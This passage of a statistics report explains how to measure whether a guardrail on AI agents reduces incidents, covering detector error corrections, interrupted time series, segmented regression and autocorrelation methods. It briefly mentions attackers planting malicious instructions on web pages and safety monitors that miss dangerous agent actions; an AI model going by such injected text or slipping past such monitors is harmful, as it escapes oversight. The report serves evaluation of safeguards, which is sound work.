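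The Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists developed in 1978 for imperfect medical tests, recovers the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

This gives (0.679% − 0.5%) ÷ (90% − 0.5%) = 0.2% for the first period and 0.1% for the second. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same formula to language models that grade other models' answers.

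The correction works only if the company knows the false positive rate very precisely. A hand check of 1,000 harmless sessions would turn up about five false alarms, which is compatible with an actual false positive rate anywhere from 0.16% to 1.2%. Over that range, the corrected incident rate for the first period runs from 0.57% to below zero, which is impossible. In the study of product recommendations, three of the four corrected rates for one catalogue were negative because the estimate of specificity rested on three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative results to zero, which avoids impossible values but doesn't make the results more informative.

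Error rates from someone else's test are a poor substitute for counts from the team's own logs, because they can vary widely between tests. According to gu-log (2026), Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions in Anthropic's own tests and missed 17% of dangerous actions. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test on 253 actions from server maintenance tasks, where the rate of wrong blocks was 19.8% and the miss rate was 81%.

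The detector's error rates can also change between the two periods of a single evaluation. Suppose the detector in the invented case mistakes some blocked attempts for incidents, so its false positive rate rises from 0.5% to 0.6% once the guardrail is on. It then flags 689 sessions in the second period. Correcting that count with the old error rates gives an incident rate of 0.21%, which makes the guardrail appear to have raised incidents slightly, although it halved them.

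Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. A language model graded two other models' answers to biology questions, and it graded one model's answers more accurately than the other's. When Fiedler corrected both scores with the same error rates, the comparison favoured the wrong model with apparent confidence. A company should therefore hand-label sessions from both periods and estimate the error rates separately for each.

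### Combining model labels with hand labels

Prediction-powered inference is a newer method that does not need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It starts from the detector's flagged rate and adds the average error in a random hand-labelled sample:

estimated rate = flagged rate + average of (hand label − detector label)

Each missed incident in the sample contributes +1, each false alarm −1, and each agreement 0. In the first period of the invented case, a sample of 2,000 sessions would contain on average 0.4 missed incidents and 10 false alarms. The estimate is 0.679% − 9.6 ÷ 2,000, or about 0.2%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased even if the detector is biased. The people who check the sample must choose it at random.

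A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the detector's labels by a weight, λ, and so relies on them less when they are noisy. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method. Their formulas give these standard errors (the typical size of the random error) for the first period, with 2,000 random hand labels among the 100,000 sessions:

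| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.18 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.16 |
| Hand labels alone | 0.10 |
| PPI++ with the best weight (λ = 0.26) | 0.09 |

Prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen here, and Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that this always holds in large samples. But both are less precise here than an estimate that ignores the detector's labels. The detector makes about 520 mistakes in 100,000 sessions, more than twice the number of true incidents, so its labels add more noise than information when given full weight. Even PPI++ is not precise enough to detect the fall the company hopes for, which is only 0.1 percentage points.

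Choosing the 2,000 sessions to label differently would help more than a better formula. People could read all 679 flagged sessions and a random 1,321 of the rest, then weight the two groups by their true sizes. The standard error would fall to about 0.04. That figure is optimistic because about three in four such samples would contain no missed incidents, and a sample with none is still compatible with roughly 225 missed incidents among all the unflagged sessions.

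Newer methods choose which items people should check as the data arrive. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents one that remains valid whenever the analyst decides to stop. On news headlines, 55% of which were misinformation, it needed 616 human labels, compared with 742 for the best rival method. But those labels gave a confidence interval 10 percentage points wide, which would be useless for estimating an incident rate of 0.2%.

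When incidents are rare, the company should hand-label more of the sessions most likely to contain a missed one. It could sort the unflagged sessions into groups by what the agent was able to damage, and read a larger share of those in which it deleted files, changed permissions or touched a production system. It has to sample randomly within each group, give each group its own weight, and use the same sorting rule before and after the switch.

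## How does an interrupted time series estimate the effect?

The classic example of an interrupted time series is a study of a 1955 road safety campaign. The campaign seemed to succeed when people compared only two yearly totals.

### The Connecticut speeding crackdown

Traffic accidents killed 324 people in Connecticut in 1955, a record for the decade. On 23 December, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that anyone convicted of speeding would lose their licence for thirty days, or longer for a repeat offence. Licence suspensions for speeding rose from 231 in the first half of 1955 to 5,398 in the first half of 1956. Deaths fell 12.3% to 284 in 1956, and Ribicoff called the programme "definitely worthwhile".

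Campbell and Ross, in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (1968), looked at the same two years as part of a series from 1951 to 1959. Annual deaths fluctuated throughout. The fall after the crackdown was less than half the previous year's rise, and only slightly larger than the falls in three other years. Even if the underlying risk had stayed the same and deaths were independent of each other, two yearly totals of this size would differ by 40 or more about one time in ten.

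The later years gave Ribicoff's claim more support, because deaths did not rise again in any year up to 1959. Campbell and Ross still found "no unequivocal proof" that the crackdown was responsible. They worried mainly about its timing. The very high number of deaths in 1955 had probably caused the crackdown, and a year like that is usually followed by one with fewer deaths, even without a crackdown.

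*Analysis of Data on the Connecticut Speeding Crackdown as a Time-Series Quasi-Experiment* (Glass, 1968) found the same problem in the monthly figures. December 1955 had the most deaths per mile driven of any month in five years. Deaths per mile also fell from December to January in six of the eight winters in the data, so they would probably have fallen in January 1956 whatever the governor did.

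### Guardrails added after a bad week

Regression to the mean happens because an exceptionally bad week is usually partly bad luck, which is unlikely to repeat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deployment has 10 incidents a week on average and that its risk never changes. If incidents are independent, about one week in twelve will have 15 or more. Those weeks average 16 incidents, and the weeks that follow them average 10. A company that responds to such a week with a useless guardrail will typically see incidents fall by 38%.

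A longer series reduces this error but doesn't remove it. Suppose there are exactly 10 incidents in each of the first 23 weeks, 16 in week 24, and 10 in every week after the switch. The high count in week 24 makes a straight line fitted to the first 24 weeks slope upwards, so the line projects 11.0 incidents for week 25 and 12.4 for week 48. The useless guardrail seems to prevent 9% of incidents in week 25 and 19% in week 48.

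The company can repeat the analysis without the week that prompted its decision, which in this example gives the correct projection of 10. But if the risk really had started to rise in week 24, leaving that week out would hide the rise and make a useful guardrail look less effective. Glass knew of no way to correct the Connecticut analysis for regression to the mean. It is safer to choose the start date for a reason unrelated to recent incidents, such as a fixed release schedule. Campbell and Ross similarly note that a tornado's effects are easier to study because nothing recorded in the earlier data could have caused the tornado.

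### Segmented regression

Most analysts estimate the effect with segmented regression, which fits one straight line before the change and another after it:

expected rate = b0 + b1 t + b2 X + b3 (t − t0) X

In the invented deployment from the start of this report, the incident rate began at 20 per 10,000 sessions and fell by 0.25 a week. Suppose the guardrail now has a real effect and prevents 3 incidents per 10,000 sessions from week 25 onwards.

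| Term | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| t | Week number | 1 to 48 |
| t0 | First week with the guardrail | 25 |
| X | 0 before t0, and 1 from t0 onwards | 0 or 1 |
| b0 | Where the first line starts, at week 0 | 20 |
| b1 | Weekly change before the guardrail | −0.25 |
| b2 | Immediate change in level at t0 | −3 |
| b3 | Change in the weekly trend after t0 | 0 |

The first two terms give the counterfactual, and the last two give the effect. In week 36, the old trend predicts 20 − 0.25 × 36 = 11 incidents per 10,000, and the observed rate is 8. The absolute effect is 3 fewer incidents per 10,000, and the relative effect is a 27% reduction. A before-and-after comparison would show a fall of 9.0, from an average of 16.9 to 7.9, which is three times the true effect.

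The relative effect depends on the week, because the rate expected from the old trend keeps falling. The same 3 incidents are 22% of the expected rate in week 25 and 38% in week 48. A company that reports a percentage should say which weeks it covers.

The term (t − t0) is easy to get wrong. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016), a widely used tutorial, printed the last term as b3 t X. A corrigendum (Lopez Bernal and colleagues, 2020) changed it to the version above. With the misprinted term, b2 is the gap between the two lines at week 0, long before the guardrail existed (Wang, Nonzee and colleagues, 2024, *Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses*). If the invented guardrail also made the rate fall by an extra 0.1 a week, the misprinted term would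 make b2 −0.5 instead of −3.

Wang and colleagues fitted both versions to data on hospital admissions for acute coronary events in Sicily, where a smoking ban began in January 2005. The immediate drop was significant (p = 0.002), but the gap at time zero was not (p = 0.18). According to *Design and statistical analysis reporting among interrupted time series studies*, of the 60 studies of medicine use that published and interpreted their model, 15 misread b2 in this way.

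### The version for counts

Incidents are counts, and the number of sessions changes from week to week. Analysts usually handle both with a Poisson regression, which models the logarithm of the expected count:

log(expected incidents) = log(sessions) + b0 + b1 t + b2 X + b3 (t − t0) X

The term log(sessions) is called an offset. Its coefficient is fixed at 1 rather than estimated, so doubling the sessions doubles the expected incidents, other things being equal. If the guardrail itself changes the number of sessions, the number of tasks is a better offset.

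Because of the logarithm, effects multiply instead of adding. The immediate effect is the rate ratio e^b2, so b2 = −0.32 means a ratio of 0.73, or 27% fewer incidents. In the smoking ban data, Lopez Bernal and colleagues used the population as the offset and found a rate ratio of 0.894 (95% confidence interval 0.864 to 0.925), or about 11% fewer admissions.

Poisson regression assumes that the variance of the counts equals their average. Incident counts often vary more than that, for example when one faulty script causes incidents in twenty sessions on the same day. Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend a scaling adjustment that widens the confidence interval to match the extra variation.

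### Step, slope and rollout

The analyst has to decide what shape of effect to look for. A guardrail that blocks forbidden commands should work from the first day, which suggests a step (b2). If the company tunes the rules every week, or users learn from the warnings, the effect should grow over time and change the slope (b3). The effect could also fade as people find ways around the guardrail. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise choosing the shape in advance, based on what is known about the mechanism. An analyst who tries several shapes on the results is more likely to find one that fits a chance fluctuation.

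Assuming the wrong shape for an effect can hide a large effect completely. Suppose the guardrail does nothing in week 25 and then prevents an additional 0.25 incidents per 10,000 every week, reaching 5.75 in week 48 and averaging 2.9. If the analyst leaves out b3 and fits the model to all 48 weeks, the estimated step is an increase of 0.1. The model then has one slope for the whole series, so the growing effect is fitted as part of the old trend.

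A gradual rollout causes a different error. Suppose the guardrail, which again prevents 3 incidents per 10,000 wherever it runs, covers 20% of sessions in week 25, 40% in week 26, 60% in week 27, 80% in week 28 and 100% from week 29. If the analyst counts every week from 25 onwards as fully guarded, segmented regression gives an immediate drop of 2.1 instead of 3, followed by a gradual improvement that isn't real. The analyst can leave out weeks 25 to 28 and set t0 to 29. In *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021) instead gave such periods a separate segment and ignored it when they calculated the effect.

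Users may also change their behaviour before the guardrail starts, for instance if the company announces it two weeks early. *Interrupted Time Series Analysis Of Count Data With Nuisance Interruptions* (2026) suggests moving the start of the analysis back to the announcement. The estimate then covers the announcement and the guardrail together.

### Weekdays and seasons

A model of daily data needs a term for each day of the week, since agents may do different work at weekends. Weekly totals avoid this problem, but holidays and the end of a financial quarter can still affect them.

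Yearly patterns are harder to adjust for. Glass had nine years of data, so he could subtract the average for each calendar month before looking for an effect. Lopez Bernal and colleagues had five years and used sine and cosine terms that repeat every twelve months. Adding these terms moved the rate ratio only from 0.894 to 0.885. A company with 48 weeks of logs has seen each season at most once. If incidents fall in July after a guardrail starts in June, the company cannot tell from the log alone whether the guardrail or the summer caused the drop.

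### How far can the trend be projected?

A projection becomes less certain with distance, especially if the earlier series is short. Suppose weekly rates scatter around a straight trend with a standard deviation of 1 per 10,000, independently from week to week. The standard error of the projected rate is then:

| Projected week | From 12 earlier weeks | From 24 earlier weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
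| 36 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 48 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

With only 12 earlier weeks, the error in week 48 is almost as large as the effect, which is 3. Real errors are often larger, because neighbouring weeks tend to resemble each other. Turner, Karahalios and colleagues used a sample of published studies in which the median series had 48 points, as many as the invented one.

According to Lopez Bernal and colleagues, the time series has no fixed minimum length, and older data can make the estimate worse if the trend has since changed. Such a change is likely with AI agents, because two years of logs may come mostly from models and tools that the company no longer uses.

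The table also assumes that the trend really is straight. The invented rate falls by 0.25 every week, but a model with a log link assumes that it falls by the same percentage every week. If both models are fitted to the first 24 weeks, with equal numbers of sessions, their lines never differ by more than 0.2 per 10,000. No one could tell from ordinary logs which was right. After that they separate:

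| | Straight line | Constant percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Projected rate, week 36 | 11.0 | 11.8 |
| Estimated effect, week 36 | −3.0 | −3.8 |
| Projected rate, week 48 | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| Estimated effect, week 48 | −3.0 | −4.9 |

Cho (2026), in *Let Time Tell*, criticises standard methods for choosing one shape for the trend and calculating the uncertainty as if that shape were certain. Cho instead uses Gaussian process regression, which allows for many smooth curves that fit the earlier data and widens the interval where those curves spread apart. In simulations with 12 to 120 months of earlier data, its 95% intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time, while intervals from segmented regression contained it much less often. The methods differed less in their estimates than in their intervals.

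A company without such a method can at least report the effect under both a straight-line trend and a percentage trend. It can also give most weight to the first weeks after the switch, when the two trends give nearly the same estimate.

### One model or a forecast?

An analyst can fit one model to the whole series, or fit the trend only to the data from before the guardrail and forecast the rest. *Dynamic causal inference with time series data* (2026) warns that people often confuse the two.

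The choice does not change the estimated effect in the basic segmented regression. In Wang and colleagues' formulas, b0 and b1 depend only on the observations before the change, so the projected line is the same either way. The results differ when the two periods share part of the model, such as a single slope or a seasonal pattern. The guarded weeks then influence the estimate of what would have happened without the guardrail, which is why the growing effect disappeared in the earlier example.

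A forecast based on weeks 1 to 24 avoids this. The differences between the observed and predicted rates show the shape of the effect without any assumption about that shape. In the example with the growing effect, the differences would start at zero and reach −5.75.

If the effect really is a step, the forecast is less precise than a model fitted to the whole series. With the same weekly scatter of 1 per 10,000, the standard error of the average effect over 24 weeks is 0.76 for the forecast and 0.58 for a whole-series model with one slope and one step. Waken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilevel non-linear interrupted time series analysis*, use the whole series even when the effect is curved and the trend can drift. They acknowledge that this is appropriate only if the trend has the right form and no other event disturbs it. A forecast is the better default for a new guardrail, because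 nobody yet knows how its effect will develop.

### False start dates

An analyst can check the method with a placebo test, which applies it to weeks when the guardrail cannot have had an effect. For the invented deployment, the analyst would drop weeks 25 to 48, pretend that the guardrail started in week 17, project the trend from weeks 1 to 16 and compare it with weeks 17 to 24, then repeat this with other false start dates. The estimated effects should be close to zero, and only about 5% of the 95% intervals should exclude zero.

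Cho ran this kind of test while estimating how a Supreme Court ruling affected handgun purchases in the United States, using data on background checks. The ruling, in June 2008, struck down a handgun ban in Washington, D.C. The periods tested came before the ruling, so there was no effect to find, but segmented regression showed one in 58 to 67% of them, while Cho's own method showed none. Without this check, an analyst using segmented regression could easily have mistaken an ordinary fluctuation for an effect of the ruling.

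Passing a placebo test is weaker evidence than failing one. Cho's test predicts only one month ahead, so it provides little evidence about a projection over half a year. It also cannot detect something new that happens on the same day as the real switch. An effect at a false date between the announcement and the switch suggests that users reacted early.

### Nothing else changed the trend

The estimate is correct only if nothing else changes the trend on the start date or in the weeks that follow. A model update, a new tool or a new detector during that time would break this assumption. Waken and colleagues also list a stable mix of people in the data as an assumption. For a company, this means that the same kinds of users keep bringing the same kinds of tasks.

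The company should list every such change before it looks at the results, and end the analysis before the next large one. Cho used only four months of data after the Supreme Court ruling, because the presidential election in November 2008 might have affected gun purchases too.

With an untreated comparison series, the analysis needs a weaker assumption. Suppose that in week 25 the company also restricts what agents can reach in all its deployments, which prevents 2 incidents per 10,000 everywhere. The guarded deployment's incident rate falls 5 below its old trend, and an analyst using only that series would attribute the whole drop to the guardrail. The unguarded deployments' rate falls 2 below its old trend. If the analyst subtracts the unguarded rate from the guarded rate each week and fits a segmented regression to the difference, the step is −3. As with difference-in-differences, this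 works only if the other change affects both series equally.

Manca, Mackay and Lewsey (2026), in *Are We in Control?*, measured how much this helps. They simulated data modelled on a Scottish pilot in which police carried naloxone, an antidote to opioid overdoses. The true effect was 2, and another event affected both the treated and untreated areas at the same time. Estimates from the treated series alone were off by about 1, half the true effect. Estimates from the difference between the two series were off by at most 0.07 when the areas had parallel trends and steady noise. Adding the untreated series to the model as another explanatory variable worked no better than leaving it out. When the trends diverged irregularly, the error was small only if the model of the difference included a flexible curve for time and had more than 56 time points.

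The Connecticut case shows why the choice of comparison matters. Campbell and Ross compared the state with New York, New Jersey, Massachusetts and Rhode Island. Death rates fell in all five states in 1956, and Rhode Island's fell by more than Connecticut's even though Rhode Island had no crackdown. But over the next three years, Rhode Island's rate rose while Connecticut's kept falling. Regression to the mean can explain a drop in 1956, but it is a poor explanation for a gap that widened for three more years.

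Glass estimated that Connecticut's death rate shifted down by 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles relative to the other four states (p = 0.065). Only 0.15 of this was a fall in Connecticut, and the remaining 0.26 was a rise in the other states. The result therefore depends heavily on whether Connecticut would have had the same rise without the crackdown. The crackdown may also have slowed drivers in neighbouring states, which would make its effect look smaller. A company could have the same problem if it uses the actions its guardrail blocks to improve the instructions that all its agents share.

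## How much does autocorrelation distort the answer?

The standard errors in the previous section assume that each week's random error is independent of the error the week before. In session logs it usually isn't, because the causes of incidents often last longer than a week. Users come back with the same habits, and a risky database migration can keep a team busy for two months. An agent in a retry loop may repeat a forbidden command every night until somebody notices. Agents look for ways around a broken tool throughout an outage. An attacker may leave the same malicious instructions on web pages for weeks.

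Autocorrelation is the tendency of neighbouring observations in time to resemble each other. The usual measure is the lag-1 autocorrelation, ρ (rho), which is the correlation between one week's error and the next week's. The error here is the distance from the trend line, so a steady trend does not count as autocorrelation. In the simplest model, called first-order autoregressive or AR(1),

error this week = ρ × error last week + new random shock

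With ρ = 0.4, if one week is 5 incidents above the trend, the next will on average be 2 above it, and the one after that 0.8 above.

### The cost in weeks of data

Autocorrelation makes the estimated effect less certain, but does not push it up or down on average. An analyst who ignores it will report too small a standard error. The variance of the average of a long series grows by a factor of about (1 + ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.4 the factor is 1.4 ÷ 0.6, or 2.3, so 48 weeks give about as much information as 21 independent ones.

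That formula does not apply directly to the change in level in a segmented regression. The last column of this table gives the factor for that change, with 24 weeks on each side of the switch:

| ρ | Variance factor for a long average | Independent weeks that 48 weeks are worth | Variance factor for the level change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 48 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 32 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 2.3 | 21 | 1.9 |
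| 0.6 | 4.0 | 12 | 2.8 |

Autocorrelation distorts the level change less because that estimate depends mainly on the weeks just before and just after the switch. A bad spell that spans the switch raises the numbers on both sides, so its effect partly cancels out.

The distortion is still large enough to change a conclusion. In the previous section's invented example, the estimated step had a standard error of 0.58 when the weeks were independent, so a step of −1.3 would be significant (p = 0.03). With the same scatter and ρ = 0.4, the standard error is 0.81 and p is 0.11. An analyst who ignored this much autocorrelation would find a significant step for about one in six guardrails that have no effect, instead of one in twenty.

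### Four corrections

Without a correction for autocorrelation, analysts fit the two lines by ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared distances between the lines and the data. The distances left after fitting are called residuals.

The Newey-West method keeps those lines and changes only the standard errors. The analyst measures the correlation between residuals one week apart, two weeks apart, and so on up to a cut-off, and gives less weight to longer gaps. With a cut-off of three weeks, the weights are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The analyst then recalculates the standard errors using these weighted correlations, treating correlations beyond the cut-off as zero.

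Prais-Winsten transforms the data to remove the correlation between successive errors. The analyst estimates ρ by regressing each residual on the previous one, then subtracts ρ times last week's value from this week's value. If ρ is 0.4 and the rate goes from 12 to 11, the new value is 11 − 0.4 × 12 = 6.2. The analyst transforms the explanatory variables the same way. The first week has no predecessor, so its values are multiplied by √(1 − ρ²) instead. The analyst then fits the lines to the transformed data, re-estimates ρ from the new residuals, and repeats the steps until ρ settles. If the original errors are AR(1), the transformed errors are independent.

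That estimate of ρ tends to be too low, because the fitted lines follow some of the slow swings in the noise and leave residuals that look less correlated than the true errors. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) reduces this bias by estimating ρ from combinations of the data that do not depend on the lines' levels or slopes, and only then fitting the lines. Analysts can add the Satterthwaite adjustment, which widens the interval to account for uncertainty in the standard error.

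ARIMA models describe each error using earlier errors, earlier shocks or both. The software fits the error model and the lines together by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. An ARIMA model that uses only the previous error is the same AR(1) model that Prais-Winsten uses, but estimated differently.

### How the corrections perform

Turner and colleagues tested these methods on simulated series of 6 to 100 points, with the change at the midpoint and ρ between 0 and 0.8. They simulated 10,000 data sets for each of 800 combinations of settings. All the methods gave the right effect on average, but most of their 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. For ordinary least squares, this coverage got worse as autocorrelated series became longer, so a company can't fix the problem just by waiting for more data.

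Every method underestimated ρ, especially in series with fewer than 24 points, where the estimates were often negative. REML came closest. With the Satterthwaite adjustment, it was the only method whose intervals reached 95% coverage in autocorrelated series, though they were sometimes wider than necessary.

A company with half a year of weekly data should correct for autocorrelation even if a test finds none, because the usual test, Durbin-Watson, often fails to detect it in short series. The test compares neighbouring residuals. In series of 48 points with a true ρ of 0.2, it detected the autocorrelation 7% of the time, was inconclusive 30% of the time and wrongly indicated none 63% of the time. Even with ρ = 0.8, it detected autocorrelation in only 26% of series with 24 points.

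The choice of correction can decide whether a result counts as significant. Turner and colleagues re-analysed a study of whether cleaning hospital rooms with bleach reduced *C. difficile* infections, which had 10 months of data before the change and 24 after. These are the estimates of the immediate change, in infections per 1,000 patient-days:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
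| Newey-West | −0.44 | −0.71 to −0.17 | 0.002 |
| Ordinary least squares | −0.44 | −0.76 to −0.13 | 0.008 |
| Prais-Winsten | −0.42 | −0.75 to −0.09 | 0.014 |
| REML | −0.37 | −0.72 to −0.01 | 0.044 |
| ARIMA | −0.42 | −0.89 to 0.05 | 0.079 |
| REML with Satterthwaite | −0.37 | −0.82 to 0.09 | 0.095 |

The Durbin-Watson test found no autocorrelation in these data, while REML estimated ρ at 0.23.

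In a companion study, Turner and colleagues applied the same six methods to 190 series from published public health research. Pairs of methods disagreed about significance in up to a quarter of the series. In 20% of series, the immediate change was significant under Newey-West but not under REML with Satterthwaite, and in 1% the reverse was true. The median estimate of ρ was 0.20 with REML but only 0.04 with ARIMA and 0.05 with Prais-Winsten. In series of at least 100 points, all three medians were between 0.19 and 0.23, which suggests that ARIMA and Prais-Winsten underestimate ρ in short series.

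### REML or Prais-Winsten?

Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues (2023), in *In praise of Prais‐Winsten*, reached a different recommendation. They simulated 20 patterns of autocorrelation in series of 20, 50, 100 and 300 points. The correlation lasted up to three time points and did not follow the AR(1) model that Prais-Winsten assumes. Average coverage, which should be 95%, was:

| Method | All lengths | 20 or 50 points |
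|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 81.3% | 84.3% |
| Newey-West | 82.9% | 74.3% |
| ARIMA-type model chosen by software | 88.3% | 80.8% |
| Prais-Winsten | 92.2% | 88.0% |
| The true error model | 82.9% | 65.2% |

The true error model did worst in short series because it has three autocorrelation parameters, and 20 or 50 points are too few to estimate them well. Prais-Winsten, which uses a slightly wrong model with only one such parameter, gave more reliable intervals.

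Turner and colleagues prefer REML, but their results are compatible with those of Bottomley and colleagues. Bottomley and colleagues did not test REML with a single autocorrelation parameter, and they recommend REML with Satterthwaite as an option for series under 20 points. When Turner and colleagues compared REML with Prais-Winsten directly, REML had better coverage. The evidence against Newey-West in short series is stronger, because Newey-West did badly in both simulations.

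Newey-West can also fail in long series. In *Multiple-group (Controlled) Interrupted Time Series Analysis with Higher-Order Autoregressive Errors*, Linden (2026) simulated one treated series and four comparison series, with errors that depended on the previous two or three periods. When the correlation was strong and persistent, Newey-West falsely detected a change in trend about 22% of the time in the shortest series and 50 to 57% of the time with 100 periods. Prais-Winsten's false detection rate stayed at about 13% or below, even when Linden fitted a one-lag model to data with two lags.

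The Newey-West cut-off explains much of this failure. In one of Linden's persistent settings, errors five periods apart have a correlation of 0.63, which a cut-off of three or four periods treats as zero. Most real series are less persistent. In the 190 published series, three quarters of the REML estimates of ρ were below 0.54. But a deployment with a few large customers on long projects could come closer to Linden's case.

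### Rates close to zero

The share of sessions with an incident must lie between 0 and 1, but an ordinary regression line can go outside that range. Linden (2026), in *Proportion Outcomes in Interrupted Time Series Analysis*, re-analysed a study of a Kenyan hospital that introduced a policy of giving patients antibiotics in the hour before surgery. The weekly share of patients who received them rose from near 0 to near 1. Linear regression predicted a negative share for six of the weeks, and its 95% intervals extended below 0 or above 1 at 35 of 66 time points. Linden used fractional logistic regression, which fits the trend on a scale that keeps every predicted share between 0 and 1. The residuals showed no sign of autocorrelation.

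Linden's other example, a study of opioid prescribing in the US health system for veterans, had the opposite problem. Its monthly shares were all well within the limits and the linear fit looked reasonable, but the original analysis had not reported any check for autocorrelation. Linden found a ρ of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.43). The corrected model gave almost the same curve, so nobody could have seen the problem from the graph.

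When an incident rate is near zero, its weekly values can easily be autocorrelated and also produce a fitted line that goes below zero. Correcting the standard errors for autocorrelation doesn't change the line, and a model that keeps its predictions within the possible range can still treat the weeks as independent. Random scatter also shrinks as a rate approaches zero. If a guardrail halves the incident rate, the weekly rates will vary less after the switch than before, whereas ordinary least squares assumes the same scatter throughout.

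No standard method deals with all of this well. Beta regression is designed for proportions and has a version with built-in autocorrelation, but it cannot handle a week with no incidents. A deployment with 500 sessions a week and an incident rate of 0.2% (invented numbers) would have no incidents in 37% of weeks. Fractional regression accepts zeros, but analysts usually combine it with Newey-West errors.

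*Beta Regression with Autoregressive Errors for Interrupted Time Series Analysis* (Linden, 2026) compared the two approaches on simulated rates that started at 10%. With 100 time points and strong, persistent autocorrelation, fractional regression with Newey-West errors found a non-existent change in trend 60 to 65% of the time. Beta regression did so 31 to 43% of the time, which is still far too often. Both did much better when the autocorrelation was mild. Incident rates are usually much lower than 10%, so these results may not carry over exactly.

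A company with many zero-count weeks could use four-week totals, although this leaves fewer data points. It could also use Poisson regression, which allows zero counts, with the adjustment for extra variation.

### Invented laws with significant effects

Data from many deployments can make the false confidence worse, because the number of observations looks so large. Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004), in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, showed this with the wages of about 540,000 American women from 1979 to 1999. They picked a random year and 25 random states, pretended that those states had passed a law, and estimated its effect on wages, repeating this hundreds of times. Only about 5% of the estimates should have been statistically significant, but 67.5% were when the standard errors treated every woman as independent. The rate was still about 44%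 after they averaged the wages in each state and year, because a state with high wages one year usually had high wages the next.

With 50 states, the share of false effects rose from 8% for 5 years of data to 20% for 11 and 49% for 21. The share fell to 5% when Bertrand and colleagues switched the invented laws on and off at random from year to year instead of leaving them in place. A guardrail normally stays on, so a slow drift in a deployment's incident rate can easily look like the guardrail's effect.

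An AR(1) correction still left 24% false effects. It underestimated ρ, and the correlation in wages also faded more slowly than an AR(1) model implies. Other methods did much better, depending on the number of states. The table gives the share of invented laws with a "significant" effect:

| Method | 50 states | 20 states | 10 states | 6 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 49% | 39% | 44% | 38% |
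| Block bootstrap | 6.5% | 13% | 23% | 44% |
| Errors clustered by state | 6.3% | 5.8% | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| One average before and one after | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.3% | 6.8% |

In a block bootstrap, the analyst repeatedly draws whole states at random, each with its full history, and recalculates the effect.

Clustering lets errors within a unit be correlated in any way, and assumes only that different units are independent. For each unit, the analyst multiplies every week's residual by a number that reflects whether the guardrail was on, adds up the results and squares the total. Errors that persist in one direction add up before the squaring, so they increase the standard error, which they would not do if the analyst squared each week separately.

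Standard errors should be clustered by the unit that received the guardrail. A company that switches it on customer by customer should cluster by customer, however many sessions each customer has, and one that switches it on by region should cluster by region, even if there are only six. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for applied researchers, recommends checking the choice with placebo tests, which estimate the effects of made-up guardrails. If far more than 5% of these seem to have an effect, the clusters are probably too small.

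### Too few units

Clustering works well with many units, but many companies will have only a handful of large customers to use as units. In a simulation with 300 units and 12 periods, *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) reports coverage of 91 to 94% for a bootstrap that resamples whole units, with ρ as high as 0.7.

The simplest remedy is to average each customer's data before and after the switch, then compare the changes between guarded and unguarded customers. This leaves one number per customer, so the analyst uses a significance threshold suited to that small sample. Bertrand and colleagues found that this method produced few false effects even with six states, but it also misses real ones. When they added a true 2% rise in wages, it detected the rise 16% of the time with 50 states. With 10 states it did so 6.5% of the time, hardly more often than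 it would report an effect by chance.

*Cluster-Robust Inference* favours two improved forms of clustering. The first calculates the standard error by leaving out each customer in turn, and uses a stricter threshold based on the number of customers. With 10 customers, an estimate has to be 2.26 standard errors from zero, rather than 1.96, to be significant at the 5% level. The second is the wild cluster bootstrap. The analyst fits a model with no guardrail effect, flips the signs of all the residuals for randomly chosen customers, and re-estimates the effect. Repeating the last two steps many times shows how large the estimate can get by chance.

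Another option is randomisation inference, which Bertrand and colleagues say works well regardless of sample size. The analyst estimates the real effect, reassigns the guardrail to random sets of customers, and counts how often a random assignment gives an effect at least as large. *The Unintended Consequences of Stay-at-Home Policies on Work Outcomes* (2020), a study of lockdown orders and content creation, used 10,000 such assignments. With six customers, three of them guarded, there are only 20 possible assignments. Swapping the guarded and unguarded customers gives an effect of the same size with the opposite sign, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. The comparison is also misleading if the company guarded its riskiest customers first, because a random set of customers would not resemble them.

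### Choosing a method by length

For a single deployment, the number of time points is the best guide, because the analyst knows it in advance. These recommendations combine the advice of Turner and colleagues with that of Bottomley and colleagues:

| Time points, before and after together | Method | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 12 | Ordinary least squares, uncorrected | Too few points to estimate ρ; treat the interval as a rough minimum |
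| 12 to 23 | REML with Satterthwaite | Intervals probably too narrow with any method |
| 24 to 99 | REML with Satterthwaite and one autocorrelation parameter; Prais-Winsten as a check | Coverage close to 95% if ρ is at most about 0.6 |
| 100 or more | REML or Prais-Winsten | Results usually similar; check the residuals and add lags if correlation remains |

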